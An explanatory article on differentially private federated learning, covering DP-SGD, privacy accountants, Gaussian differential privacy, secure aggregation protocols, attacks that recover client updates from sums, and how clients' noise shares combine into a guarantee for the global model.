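# Differentially private training with secure aggregation: which guarantees reach the global model

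## What are DP-SGD, the privacy accountant and secure aggregation?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, called clients, without pooling the data. The clients may be phones holding typed messages or hospitals holding patient records. Each client trains on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared global model and sends it back to the clients. The raw data stays with the clients, but the training results can still reveal a good deal about it, so researchers add two protections. Differential privacy uses random noise to limit how much any output can depend on one person's data. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' contributions but not the individual contributions.

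DP-SGD and secure aggregation work well together because the small amounts of noise that many clients add become a large amount in the sum the server sees. How far the resulting guarantee extends, and whether it covers the finished model, depends on the training procedure, especially on how much local computation each client does before the server sums the updates.

### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) introduced the standard procedure in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* to save bandwidth. They estimated that a phone uploads at 1 MB/s or less and joins only a few rounds of training a day, while processing its small local dataset takes very little computation. So they had each client do more steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a neural network, between contacts with the server. At each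 step the client computes the gradient on a small batch of records (the direction of parameter change that raises the model's error on that batch fastest) and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction.

One round of federated averaging goes like this:

1. The server picks a random subset of clients and sends each of them the current global model, w.
2. Each client makes a local copy of w, splits its records into batches and takes one gradient step per batch, passing through its data E times. With n records and batches of size B, that makes E·n/B local steps.
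3. Each client subtracts w from the local model it has ended up with. The difference is its update, which it sends to the server.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to w. The result is the global model for the next round.

McMahan and colleagues had clients send whole models and weighted the average by the number of records each client holds. *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Heikkilä, 2024) instead has clients send updates and weights them equally, which makes it clear that the server needs only the sum of the updates.

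If each client takes a single local step on all of its data, and the server uses the averaging weights of McMahan and colleagues, a round is equivalent to one ordinary gradient step on the pooled data. This stops being true with a second local step, because each client then computes its gradient at a different model, and the average of the resulting models isn't guaranteed to be good. McMahan and colleagues tested this kind of averaging on two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, trained on separate samples of 600 images. The average was useless when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging starts every client from the same model in each round, and in the experiments it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronised SGD.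 Few practitioners would want to give up that saving for a simpler privacy proof.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised algorithm. In the version that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, an algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

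Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring datasets differ in one protected unit, which may be a single record or all of one client's data. Abadi and colleagues call two datasets neighbours if one contains a record that the other lacks. Some authors instead replace one record with another, which can change a sum by twice as much, so ε values under the two conventions are not directly comparable. The calculations below use the first convention, in which a record is added or removed.

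At ε = 1 and δ = 0, any outcome is at most 2.7 times as likely with a given record in the dataset as without it. At ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000. The δ allows for a small probability that the bound fails, and it should be well below one over the number of records. The probabilities come only from the algorithm's randomness. The bound holds for every dataset, so it also holds against an attacker who knows, or even chose, all the other records.

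The usual way to achieve this for a numerical result is to add noise in proportion to the result's sensitivity, which is the most it can change between neighbouring datasets. If each record contributes one vector of length at most C, removing a record changes the sum of the vectors by at most C, so the sum's sensitivity is C. The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate of the result before releasing it.

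Post-processing also preserves differential privacy, meaning that computation on the private output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the data again. Once a server holds a properly noised sum, it can round or average the sum, add it to an old model and publish the result without further privacy loss.

### Gaussian differential privacy

Pairs of ε and δ are awkward to add up over thousands of steps. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) gives a simpler measure for normal noise, based on a statistical test. An attacker sees the output and must decide whether a certain person, Alice, is in the dataset, and can err by raising a false alarm or by missing her. An algorithm is μ-Gaussian differentially private, or μ-GDP, if this decision is at least as hard as telling from one draw whether a normal distribution with variance 1 has mean 0 or mean μ.

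For the Gaussian mechanism the description is exact. With and without Alice, the output follows two normal distributions with the same spread s and with centres at most C apart. Measured in units of the spread, the distance between them is

μ = C/s.

If the attacker accepts a 5% false alarm rate, they detect Alice 26% of the time at μ = 1 and 91% of the time at μ = 3. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. At μ = 6 and above, the guarantee provides almost no protection.

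A single μ stands for a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, an algorithm is μ-GDP exactly when, for every ε ≥ 0, it is (ε, δ)-differentially private with

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For μ = 1, the curve gives δ ≈ 0.13 at ε = 1, δ ≈ 0.0015 at ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001 at ε ≈ 4.4. Papers usually report ε for a fixed, small δ.

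The main convenience is composition, the rule for several releases from the same data. If the releases have parameters μ₁ to μ_T, then together they are μ-GDP with

μ = √(μ₁² + … + μ_T²).

The rule has a geometric explanation. T independent normal draws form a point in T dimensions, and including Alice's data shifts the centre of that point's distribution by μ₁ along the first axis, μ₂ along the second and so on. The distribution has the same spread in every direction, so only the length of the total shift matters, which by Pythagoras's theorem is √(μ₁² + … + μ_T²). A hundred releases, each with noise ten times the sensitivity, have μ = 0.1 each and μ = 1 together. Dong and colleagues also proved that the combined guarantee for many releases of almost any kind, each leaking a little, approaches this Gaussian form, which makes μ a natural summary of a long training run.

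### DP-SGD, line by line

It would be simplest to train a network in the ordinary way and add noise once, to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues rejected this because nobody has a useful bound on how far one record can move the final parameters of a neural network, and noise for the worst case would ruin the model. They bounded each record's influence on every step of the training instead. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, starts from N records, a target batch size L, a clipping norm C and a noise multiplier σ, and repeats five lines:

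1. Sample a batch by including each record independently with probability q = L/N.
2. Compute the gradient at the current model separately for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient: if it is longer than C, shrink it to length C, and otherwise leave it alone.
4. Sum the clipped gradients and add normal noise with standard deviation s = σC to every coordinate.
5. Divide by L, multiply by the learning rate and move the model by that amount in the opposite direction.

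Clipping each record's gradient before summing gives the sum a sensitivity of C. Ordinary training often clips only after averaging over the batch, which is not enough here because one record with a very large gradient could still greatly change the average. Since the sum has bounded sensitivity, line 4 is a Gaussian mechanism, with privacy parameter μ = C/s = 1/σ for a record that is certain to be in the batch. Line 5 is post-processing, since it uses only the noisy sum and fixed numbers.

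DP-SGD takes more computation and memory than ordinary training because it computes a separate gradient for every record instead of one for the batch. A small C distorts the direction of the step, while a large C adds more noise, which grows in proportion to C. As a rule of thumb, Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. On the handwritten digits, their private network reached 97% accuracy at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5, all with δ = 0.00001, against 98.3% without privacy. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, they got 73% at ε = 8, while the same architecture without noise got about 80%. These results are from 2016 and used small networks, but a smaller ε generally lowers accuracy.

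### What the accountant computes

The privacy accountant calculates the overall privacy guarantee for a training run. It takes the sampling probability q, the noise multiplier σ, the number of steps T and a chosen δ, and returns ε. It doesn't use the data, because it works out the worst case over all neighbouring datasets. A trainer can therefore run it in advance to choose the noise for a target ε, or stop training when ε reaches a set limit.

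Composition alone would make long training hopeless. Take σ = 4 and T = 10,000 steps, settings that Abadi and colleagues use as an illustration. If every record took part in every step, the total would be √10,000 / 4 = 25, far beyond the point at which μ promises anything. Random batches change this because, as *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) puts it in its account of sampling, a record influences the training only in the rounds in which it lands in the batch. In all other rounds its privacy is perfect. The attacker does not know which rounds are which, and this uncertainty lowers the loss further. The standard theorem, in the form that *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025) gives, takes a step that is (ε, δ)-private for the records in its batch and turns it into one that is

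(log(1 + p(e^ε − 1)), pδ)-private

for the whole dataset, where p is the probability of inclusion. With ε = 1 and p = 0.01, the new ε is 0.017. For small ε the cost shrinks almost in proportion to p.

If each batch in the example contains 1% of the records on average, 10,000 steps amount to 100 passes through the data. For this case, with δ = 0.00001, Abadi and colleagues calculated an ε of 9.34 using the best general composition theorem of the time. Their own method, the moments accountant, gave 1.26 for the same algorithm and noise. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability with the record and its probability without it, and it varies with the noise. The moments accountant bounds the moments of this loss at each step, adds the bounds over all steps and converts the total to (ε, δ) only at the end, which loses less information. Later accountants take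 the same approach but track privacy differently. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one that tracks Rényi differential privacy, a related measure that also adds up over steps, and one that uses the central limit theorem behind Gaussian differential privacy.

The ε of 1.26 depends on truly random, secret sampling as well as small batches. If each record appeared in exactly one step per pass, and the attacker knew which, the record would take part in 100 steps. The total would be μ = √100 / 4 = 2.5, or an ε of about 13. Implementations often fall short of truly random sampling. Abadi and colleagues shuffled the data and cut it into batches for efficiency, although their proof assumed independent draws. *Fundamental Limitations* treats shuffling and independent sampling as separate mechanisms with different amounts of amplification, because shuffling makes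 the rounds depend on one another. An ε computed for independent sampling therefore may not hold for a run that shuffles. Which sampling scheme leaks least is still an open question, and *Less Random, More Private* (2026) is an attempt to settle it from first principles.

### Why the steps compose

Each step of DP-SGD depends on the earlier ones, because it computes its gradients at the model the previous step produced. If Alice's record was in the first batch, it slightly changed the model and therefore the gradient of every other record in the second batch. The second sum could then differ by much more than C between training with her record and training without it, so the noise might seem too small.

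Alice's record can also affect later steps through the model they start from. The composition theorem covers this influence because it is adaptive. In Dong and colleagues' version, each mechanism may take all earlier outputs as input, provided it is private for every fixed value of that input. DP-SGD meets this requirement. For any fixed starting model, each record shared by the two neighbouring datasets has the same gradient in both, so the sums differ only by Alice's clipped gradient, which has length at most C. The noise added in that step covers this difference. Alice's indirect influence adds no further privacy loss, because the starting model is a function of earlier noisy sums, whose loss the accountant has already counted.

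So the proof assumes an observer who has seen every noisy gradient and every intermediate model. Abadi and colleagues state this assumption when they call the earlier outputs "public". Most real attackers see less, perhaps only the final model. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) analyses the release of the whole sequence because the final model is post-processing of the noisy gradients. The assumption may overstate what a real attacker learns, but it makes the proof short.

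The proof requires that, at each step, the observer has already seen the starting model or can compute it from what they have seen. It also requires that the step's output carries all the noise that the accountant counts. Both conditions hold when one party trains on one dataset, because the observer sees the same noisy sum that updated the model. Both can also hold in federated learning with one local step per round, because every client starts from the global model that the server has just sent out. A client's second local step, however, starts from a local model that the server never receives.

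### Secure aggregation

In federated averaging, the server needs only the sum of the users' updates, but a single update can reveal information about its user. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard. Such a model commonly has parameters specific to each word, whose gradients are non-zero only if the user typed that word. Anyone who sees the update can therefore tell which words the user recently typed. The sum over many users reveals only that at least one of them typed a given word.

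Their protocol hides individual updates behind masks that cancel in the sum. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts. All arithmetic is modulo some R larger than any possible sum, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Suppose R = 100 and three clients hold the values 5, 12 and 8. Clients 1 and 2 agree on the mask 37, clients 1 and 3 on 81, and clients 2 and 3 on 60.

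| Client | Value | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | + 37 + 81 | 123, which wraps to 23 |
| 2 | 12 | − 37 + 60 | 35 |
| 3 | 8 | − 81 − 60 | −133, which wraps to 67 |

The server adds 23, 35 and 67, gets 125, and wraps it to 25, the correct sum of 5, 12 and 8. The messages reveal nothing more about the values. For example, 20, 1 and 4 also add up to 25, and with the masks 50, 53 and 84 they produce the same three messages. Because the masks are uniformly random, every set of values with the right total is equally likely to produce these messages.

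In practice, an update is a long vector with one number per parameter. Clients round these values to whole numbers before masking them, so any privacy noise the masks cover must also be in whole numbers. Each pair of clients derives a short shared seed by Diffie–Hellman key agreement, a standard method for establishing a shared secret over an open channel. Both clients then expand the seed into the same full-length mask with a pseudorandom generator, so they don't have to send the mask itself.

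Phones often lose their connection, and a missing message leaves its masks uncancelled. If client 2 drops out in the example, the server computes 23 + 67 = 90, although the remaining values add up to 13. Bonawitz and colleagues have each client split the key behind its pairwise masks into shares and distribute them among the others beforehand, so that any group above a set threshold can rebuild the key and a smaller group learns nothing about it. When a client drops out, the remaining clients send the server their shares, and the server removes the leftover masks. But if client 2 was only slow and its message arrives later, the server could use those masks to uncover client 2's value. Each client therefore adds a second, private mask and distributes shares of that too. For each client, the server may request only one of the two kinds of shares, and honest clients never release both.

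Bonawitz and colleagues put the traffic of secure aggregation at 1.73 times that of sending the vectors in the clear, for about a thousand clients and a million parameters. With many clients, computation is the heavier burden, and according to *LightSecAgg* (2021), rebuilding the masks of dropped clients is a major bottleneck. Masking takes little time in small groups. In *SecFD-FL* (2026), a system that forecasts the charging load of electric cars, masks for five clients and 46,860 parameters take about 10 milliseconds per client per round, while local training takes several seconds.

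Large deployments have moved towards committees. In *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026), each client splits the update itself into shares and sends them to a few hundred clients acting as aggregators, who add up the shares they receive and return only the totals. With 100,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, one round took 65 seconds including set-up, against 298 seconds for OPA, the best earlier protocol in the comparison. The computing times come from server processors and the transmission times from assumed 5G speeds, so real phones may well be slower. The aggregators' load also grows with the size of the model. For a million clients and a million parameters, Mehmood and colleagues estimate that each aggregator would download more than 12 GB per round in the fastest configuration. A larger committee reduces that to about 269 MB, and the protocol is still three times as fast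 as OPA.

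## What does each technique protect when used alone?

Secure aggregation hides each client's update, but the server still learns the exact sum. The clients learn nearly as much, because each can subtract one round's global model from the next to get the average update. Apart from rounding, the protocol doesn't change the final model, so any attack on that model works as well as it would without secure aggregation. *FPLIER* (2026), a federated version of a method for analysing gene activity, uses secure aggregation without noise, in settings that looked safe in its own tests, and leaves differential privacy for later work.

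*Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) describes a scheme that encrypts client updates instead of masking them. It notes that if all clients but one collude, they can recover the remaining client's update from the aggregated result. It treats this leak as inherent in computing a sum and outside the scope of secure computation.

The same subtraction shows why an exact sum has no differential privacy guarantee in the usual sense. Differential privacy must hold even against an attacker who knows every other record. Such an attacker can compute the other clients' updates and subtract them from the sum, unless the clients' random choice of batches prevents this.

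A real server knows far less than the attacker in standard differential privacy, who is assumed to know all the other records. Noiseless privacy drops this assumption and counts the attacker's uncertainty about those records as noise. *Towards Extending Noiseless Privacy* (2016), which builds on this idea, gives the example of releasing the average income of a large group, which few people would consider a breach of anyone's privacy. If the other clients' updates vary enough, they might hide a single update without any added noise.

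Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, estimated this effect with mutual information, which measures how much the sum reduces the server's uncertainty about one client's contribution on average. They assumed that all clients draw their data from the same distribution and take one gradient step per round on B records. Under some further conditions on the gradients, the leakage per round is at most

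c·d\*/((N − 1)B) + (d\*/2)·log(N/(N − 1)),

where N is the number of clients, d\* is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, and c is a constant that depends on the gradients' distribution. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. When Elkordy and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, the estimated leakage was below 5% of the information in a batch. It grew with the number of rounds.

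Even a small leak can allow a harmful inference. With d\* = 1,000 and N = 100, the logarithmic term alone allows about 7 bits, and whether a particular person took part is only one bit of information. Average leakage can also be low while a few clients with unusual data are badly exposed.

### Guessing one update from the sum

Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, looked at the worst case instead. They treat secure aggregation as a privacy mechanism for one client. The client puts in its update x, and the server gets x + y, where y is the sum of all the other updates. They judge the mechanism by local differential privacy, which requires the (ε, δ) inequality to hold for any two updates that the client might submit. The test is a guessing game:

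1. A challenger picks two possible updates for the client, x and x′, and shows both to the server.
2. The client submits one of them, and the other clients submit ordinary updates.
3. The server sees the exact sum and guesses which of the two the client sent.

With many independent clients, y approximately follows a normal distribution, by the central limit theorem. The server can estimate its mean and covariance by simulating clients on similar data, and then check whether x or x′ makes the observed sum more likely. For normally distributed y, the difficulty of the guess depends on a single number,

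Δ = √((x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of y. This is the distance between the two candidates, measured in units of the spread of y in that direction. It plays the same role as μ in Gaussian differential privacy.

Ngo and colleagues ran this game on the first round of federated averaging, with 60, 70 or 90 of 100 clients taking part. Each client trained a single-layer network for one pass over its data. The network had 210 parameters for census records and 7,850 for images of handwritten digits. The server estimated the distribution of y from 25,000 simulated updates. The challenger searched 5,000 simulated updates (1,000 for the digits) for the pair that was easiest to tell apart.

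On the census data, the server could keep both its false alarm rate and its miss rate to 0.5%, which corresponds to a μ of about 5. Raising the number of participants from 60 to 90 made little difference, and δ was still above 0.1 at ε = 7. The server made even fewer errors on the digits. When the clients held different mixtures of digits, the measured leakage reached an ε of about 7.2, the highest value that 5,000 games per starting model can demonstrate.

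The challenger deliberately picked a pair that was easy to tell apart and gave the server both candidates, which a real server would rarely have. The experiment therefore rules out a strong guarantee that holds for every client, but it doesn't show that a server can routinely recognise typical clients. In other ways the set-up favoured privacy, because the server saw only one round and the clients' data was independent. If the clients' updates were related, the sum would reveal more about each of them.

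The crowd fails to hide one client because the updates have so many parameters. Suppose that each parameter of an update has a typical size of r. In a single parameter, two opposite updates differ by about 2r, while the sum of n other updates has a spread of about r√n. The difference is 2/√n of the spread, which is hard to notice when n is large. But the server sees d parameters at once, and the small differences add up by Pythagoras's theorem, just as privacy losses do over many releases. The total is

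2√(d/n).

Ngo and colleagues proved that Δ is at least this large if the clients' updates have length at most r√d and the target client may submit any update within that limit. The proof also covers correlated parameters. With 89 other clients, the bound is 3.1 for the census model and 18.8 for the digits model. Lowering it to 1 takes four clients per parameter, or four million for a model with a million parameters. Aggregating the model in smaller pieces doesn't help, because the losses from the pieces compose.

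Summing does help against ordinary attacks, in which the attacker doesn't choose the targets. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes using a statistical method, rather than a neural network, to look for patterns of immune-cell activity across several institutions. It scores how well an attacker can tell whether a donor was in the data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An attacker who saw each institution's results separately scored 0.906, and one who saw only the merged result scored 0.609. Without secure aggregation, the score rose from 0.61 at 130 donors per institution to 0.98 at 20, so small institutions have the most to gain from it. These scores come from one standard attack, and a better attack might score higher.

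*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports that summed gradients from the large language model Llama-3.1-8B still revealed enough about the clients' data for a dishonest server to carry out its attack. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) still makes the assumption that Ngo and colleagues tested, arguing that global parameters don't reveal individual inputs because they combine many clients' updates. The scheme it proposes also adds noise, so the scheme's formal guarantee doesn't depend on that argument.

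### Comparing sums from different rounds

The guessing game uses a single round. Over many rounds, a server can also compare sums from different groups of clients, as So, Ali and colleagues pointed out in *Securing Secure Aggregation*. For example, suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 hold the values 5, 12 and 8 in every round. Clients 1 and 2 take part in the first round, clients 2 and 3 in the second, and clients 1 and 3 in the third. Secure aggregation works correctly each time, so the server learns only the sums 17, 20 and 13. From these it can compute client 1's value as (17 + 13 − 20)/2 = 5.

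In general, each round gives the server one linear equation in the N clients' unknown local models, and N independent equations are enough to solve for every model. So and colleagues show that if the server picks a fixed fraction of clients at random each round, N rounds are enough with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as N grows.

Local models do change between rounds, which adds unknowns and makes recovery harder, but they change little once training has nearly converged. The long version of *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) tests the attack with 40 clients, 8 of them chosen per round, on a network for recognising handwritten digits. From the global models of rounds 260 to 299, the server estimated every client's local model by least squares, with an average squared error of 0.17% of the model's squared length. This small error may overstate the attack's strength, since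 the server already knows most of each local model from the global one. More worryingly, So and colleagues could reconstruct training images from the recovered models, with a quality similar to the originals.

Their remedy is to divide the clients into batches of T that always take part together or not at all. With eight clients in four pairs and two pairs per round, the server can isolate at most the sum of one pair's updates. But if one client drops out, its whole batch has to sit out the round, which leaves fewer updates to average. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 12 clients chosen per round, accuracy was 65.0% with batches of six and 64.6% with random selection, but only 55.7% with batches of twelve.

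Batching prevents the server from separating the clients within a batch, but the server may still recover the batch's exact sum. The guessing game could then be easier than before, because each client in a batch of six is mixed with only five others.

### Other clients' updates as noise

In *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, Zhang, Ezzeldin and colleagues (2024) asked when the randomness in the other clients' updates is enough to guarantee differential privacy. Ngo and colleagues treated the other clients' data as unknown to the server, while Zhang and colleagues treated every dataset as fixed and counted only the random choice of batches as noise, which is closer to the standard definition.

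In an example with four clients, the updates of clients 1, 2 and 3 are all zero in the last quarter of the parameters, and client 4's update is not. Client 4's values for those parameters therefore appear unmasked in the sum of the updates. The keyboard model from the previous section has the same problem when only one client has typed a certain word.

In general, if the gradient of Alice's record is not a linear combination of the other records' gradients, then a sum that includes it could not have come from a dataset without her record. No finite ε covers that case, so δ would have to be at least the probability that her record is in the batch, which is the batch size divided by the size of the client's dataset. That might be 1%, which is far too high for δ.

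Neural networks usually violate this condition because they have more parameters than there are training records. If 50 clients hold 1,000 records each, their gradients span at most 50,000 dimensions, so a model with a million parameters has at least 950,000 dimensions in which no client's update varies. Even a gradient within the span may reveal that its record was used, because ordinary batch sampling can produce only finitely many different sums from a given dataset, and adding a record will generally produce sums that were impossible without it.

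Zhang and colleagues prove that the sum can be differentially private under an unusual kind of sampling, in which each client weights its records' gradients with normally distributed random numbers. The proof requires the resulting noise to have some variance in every direction, and ε falls as the smallest of these variances grows. Adding clients lowers ε because their variances add up. For a large network, the smallest variance is zero, so the condition fails. The proof still works if all possible gradients lie in a common smaller space, and there is some evidence that gradients concentrate in one during training. But checking this would require examining every client's individual gradients, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

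One compromise is to add noise only where the other updates provide too little randomness. Earlier noiseless methods could not do this. According to *Empirical Differential Privacy* (2019), when the natural randomness falls short of the target, they do not reduce the amount of noise that must be added. Zhang and colleagues proposed a method in which each client analyses the covariance of its gradients and adds noise only in the directions with too little variation. They tested it with 50 clients on handwritten digits. It was more accurate than ordinary batch training with equal noise in all directions, but less accurate than computing gradients on each client's full dataset and adding equal noise. It also took the most computation of the three, because it decomposes large covariance matrices. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, in practice, clients still have to add noise.

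### DP-SGD without secure aggregation

If clients send their updates to the server unmasked but each runs DP-SGD on its own records, an accountant for a client's own steps gives each of its records an (ε, δ) guarantee against the server and anyone else who sees the update. The guarantee still holds when the client takes several local steps per round, because the proof for DP-SGD covers an observer who sees every noisy step, and the server sees only the result of the last step. The accountant counts only noise that the client itself adds.

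The global model has at least the same guarantee. To see why, suppose that only client 1 holds Alice's record, and consider one round that starts from a fixed global model w. Call client 1's update u and all the other updates together v. The other clients compute v from w, their own data and their own random numbers, so v has the same distribution with or without Alice's record and is independent of u. The server computes the new global model as some function g(u, v). If v is held fixed, whether g(u, v) falls in a set S depends only on u, so the guarantee for u gives

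Pr[g(u, v) ∈ S, with Alice] ≤ e^ε · Pr[g(u, v) ∈ S, without Alice] + δ.

This inequality holds for every value of v, and v has the same distribution on both sides, so the inequality also holds on average over v. The new global model is therefore (ε, δ)-differentially private for Alice's record. This is the post-processing rule, with the other clients' updates serving as random numbers unrelated to Alice.

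In the next round, the other clients start from a global model that Alice's record has influenced, so their updates may depend on her too. Adaptive composition accounts for this, as it does between steps of DP-SGD, because the argument above works for every fixed starting model. The sum of client 1's privacy losses over all rounds therefore covers every update and every global model, including the final one, with nothing added for the other clients' training.

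The proof holds only if each record belongs to one client. If two clients hold copies of Alice's record, her privacy loss combines the losses from both. If clients add different amounts of noise, each record has the guarantee of the client that holds it, and a single ε for the whole model must be the largest ε of any client.

This is a solid guarantee, but it takes a lot of noise. To give a record μ = 1 in a single full-batch step, a client must add noise with a standard deviation of C, the clipping norm. Independent noise from 100 clients adds up to a standard deviation of 10C, although C would be enough to hide one record in the sum. In general, the sum of n clients' updates has √n times the noise needed. It would take 10,000 clients adding their own noise to make the average as precise as that of 100 clients whose trusted server adds the noise once.

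Even central noise, the smaller amount, can greatly reduce accuracy. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) tests DP-SGD with central noise on Texas 100, a public benchmark for attacks that try to detect whether a record was in the training data. Settings that moderately reduced accuracy left some leakage, and eliminating it reduced accuracy by about thirty points. Local noise at the same ε would be √n times larger.

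Clients could add less noise and accept a larger ε, but then their updates would be poorly protected. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to combine cryptography with differential privacy, collects results on attacks that reconstruct training records from gradients. With local noise at ε near 0.1, these attacks did little better than random guessing. At ε near 10, a server with a model trained on similar data could reconstruct records in small tests, and at ε near 1,000 the noise did not hinder a dishonest server.

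Better engineering will not remove the main weakness of either technique used alone. A secure aggregation protocol still outputs the exact sum, however fast or secure it becomes. As long as the server sees individual updates, each client's noise must protect that client's records on its own. Clients can avoid the excess noise this requires only if the server cannot separate their updates, and secure aggregation ensures that it cannot.

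## How do the clients' noise shares add up in the sum?

When the server sees only the sum of the updates, only the sum needs enough noise for differential privacy. Each client can add a small part of that noise, its noise share, and rely on the other clients for the rest. The guarantee is easiest to prove when each client takes one local step per round, because the clients' noisy gradients then add up to the noisy gradient sum of one DP-SGD step on the pooled data.

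### Three ways to place the noise

Suppose that N clients each compute one gradient per record at the current global model, clip every gradient to length C and add up the results. The aim is to give each record the guarantee that DP-SGD would give it with noise of standard deviation σC. There are three ways to arrange this:

- In the local arrangement, each client adds noise of σC to its own gradient sum. Every record has the full guarantee even against a server that reads each update, but the noise in the total is √N·σC.
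- In the central arrangement, clients send their gradient sums without noise, and the server adds noise of σC once. The total has as little noise as the guarantee allows, but the clients have to trust the server with their raw gradients.
- In the joint arrangement, each client adds noise of σC/√N, and secure aggregation reveals only the total. The total has noise of σC, as in the central arrangement, and no single party has to be trusted with raw gradients.

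The literature usually calls the joint arrangement distributed differential privacy. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, presents it as the way to get the accuracy of central noise without fully trusting the server. Google has used it for next-word prediction on its phone keyboard. Flower's *Differential Privacy*, a documentation page for an open-source federated learning framework, explains only the central and local arrangements, so a reader who starts there could wrongly conclude that clients must choose between trusting the server and losing accuracy.

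Central noise can give much higher accuracy than local noise. In experiments for *SoK*, 100 clients per round trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. The network reached 92.3% accuracy without noise. At ε = 1 it reached 87.1% with central noise and 39.6% with local noise, and at ε = 8 the figures were 90.0% and 69.6%. The joint arrangement should match the central figures as long as no clients pool what they know, because the sum contains the same amount of noise.

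Several servers can also generate the central noise together inside a cryptographic protocol, so that none of them knows it. In the same experiments, a training step took 3.11 seconds with this method, compared with 0.25 seconds when each client drew its own share. Drawing the shares accounted for only about 2% of the running time.

### Why the shares are enough

Call client i's sum of clipped gradients gᵢ and its noise share zᵢ. Each coordinate of zᵢ is an independent normal random number with standard deviation σC/√N. Secure aggregation gives the server

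S = (g₁ + … + g_N) + (z₁ + … + z_N).

The sum of independent normal random variables is normal, and their variances add. The total noise therefore has variance N·(σC/√N)² = σ²C² and standard deviation σC. *DP-Hype* (2025), a method for a few institutions to choose training settings together, uses the same rule and short proof. Heikkilä states more generally that, for a fixed joint guarantee, the noise each client must add falls in proportion to 1/√N.

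The noise in the sum has grown with the number of clients, but the influence of a single record hasn't. To see this, remove Alice's record from client 1:

1. Every client computes its gradients at the global model w that the server has just sent out. For a fixed w, as in a single step of DP-SGD, only Alice's clipped gradient drops out of the total, which therefore moves by at most C.
2. The total carries normal noise of σC, so this is a Gaussian mechanism with μ = C/(σC) = 1/σ.
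3. The server also receives the masked messages, but they tell it nothing beyond S, so its guarantee is the same.

Step 3 depends on cryptography, which an attacker could in principle break. According to *SoK*, the usual way to account for this is to add the probability of a break to δ. With typical settings, that probability is around 2⁻¹²⁸, too small to matter.

The guarantee for the global model follows by post-processing. With a common learning rate γ, the new global model is

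w′ = w − (γ/N)·S.

The server computes the new global model w′ from S and public numbers, so w′ is also 1/σ-GDP. The same proof applies when the next round starts from w′, which is now public. By adaptive composition, all the sums and global models from T rounds, including the final model, are together √T/σ-GDP.

With secure aggregation, the noise of all N clients protects Alice, rather than client 1's noise alone. This relies on the assumption in step 1 that all clients compute their gradients at a model the server already knows. That assumption fails from the second local step on.

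### One hundred clients

Suppose there are 100 clients, the clipping norm is C = 1 and the total noise has standard deviation 5, so σ = 5. In the joint arrangement, each client adds noise with standard deviation 5/√100 = 0.5.

A record changes a client's update, and therefore the sum, by at most 1. The noise is 0.5 in one update and 5 in the sum, so μ is 2 for someone who sees the update and 0.2 for someone who sees only the sum. At δ = 0.00001, these correspond to ε = 10.0 and ε = 0.73. With ε = 10, an outcome can be 22,000 times as likely with Alice's record as without it, and with ε = 0.73 only about twice as likely. An attacker who accepts a 5% false alarm rate could detect her record 64% of the time from the update, but only 7% of the time from the sum.

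| | Local | Joint | Central |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise each client adds | 5 | 0.5 | none |
| Noise in the sum | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Noise in the average over clients | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| μ for someone who sees one update | 0.2 | 2 | no guarantee |
| μ for someone who sees only the sum | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Against someone who sees only the sum, the local arrangement gives a stronger guarantee than intended, with μ = 0.02, or an ε of about 0.06. If secure aggregation already hides the updates, most of the noise this arrangement adds is unnecessary.

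The gap widens over a training run. After 25 rounds on all the data, μ for the sums is 0.2 × √25 = 1, which corresponds to an ε of about 4.4. For someone who has seen all of one client's updates, μ is 10, which gives practically no protection.

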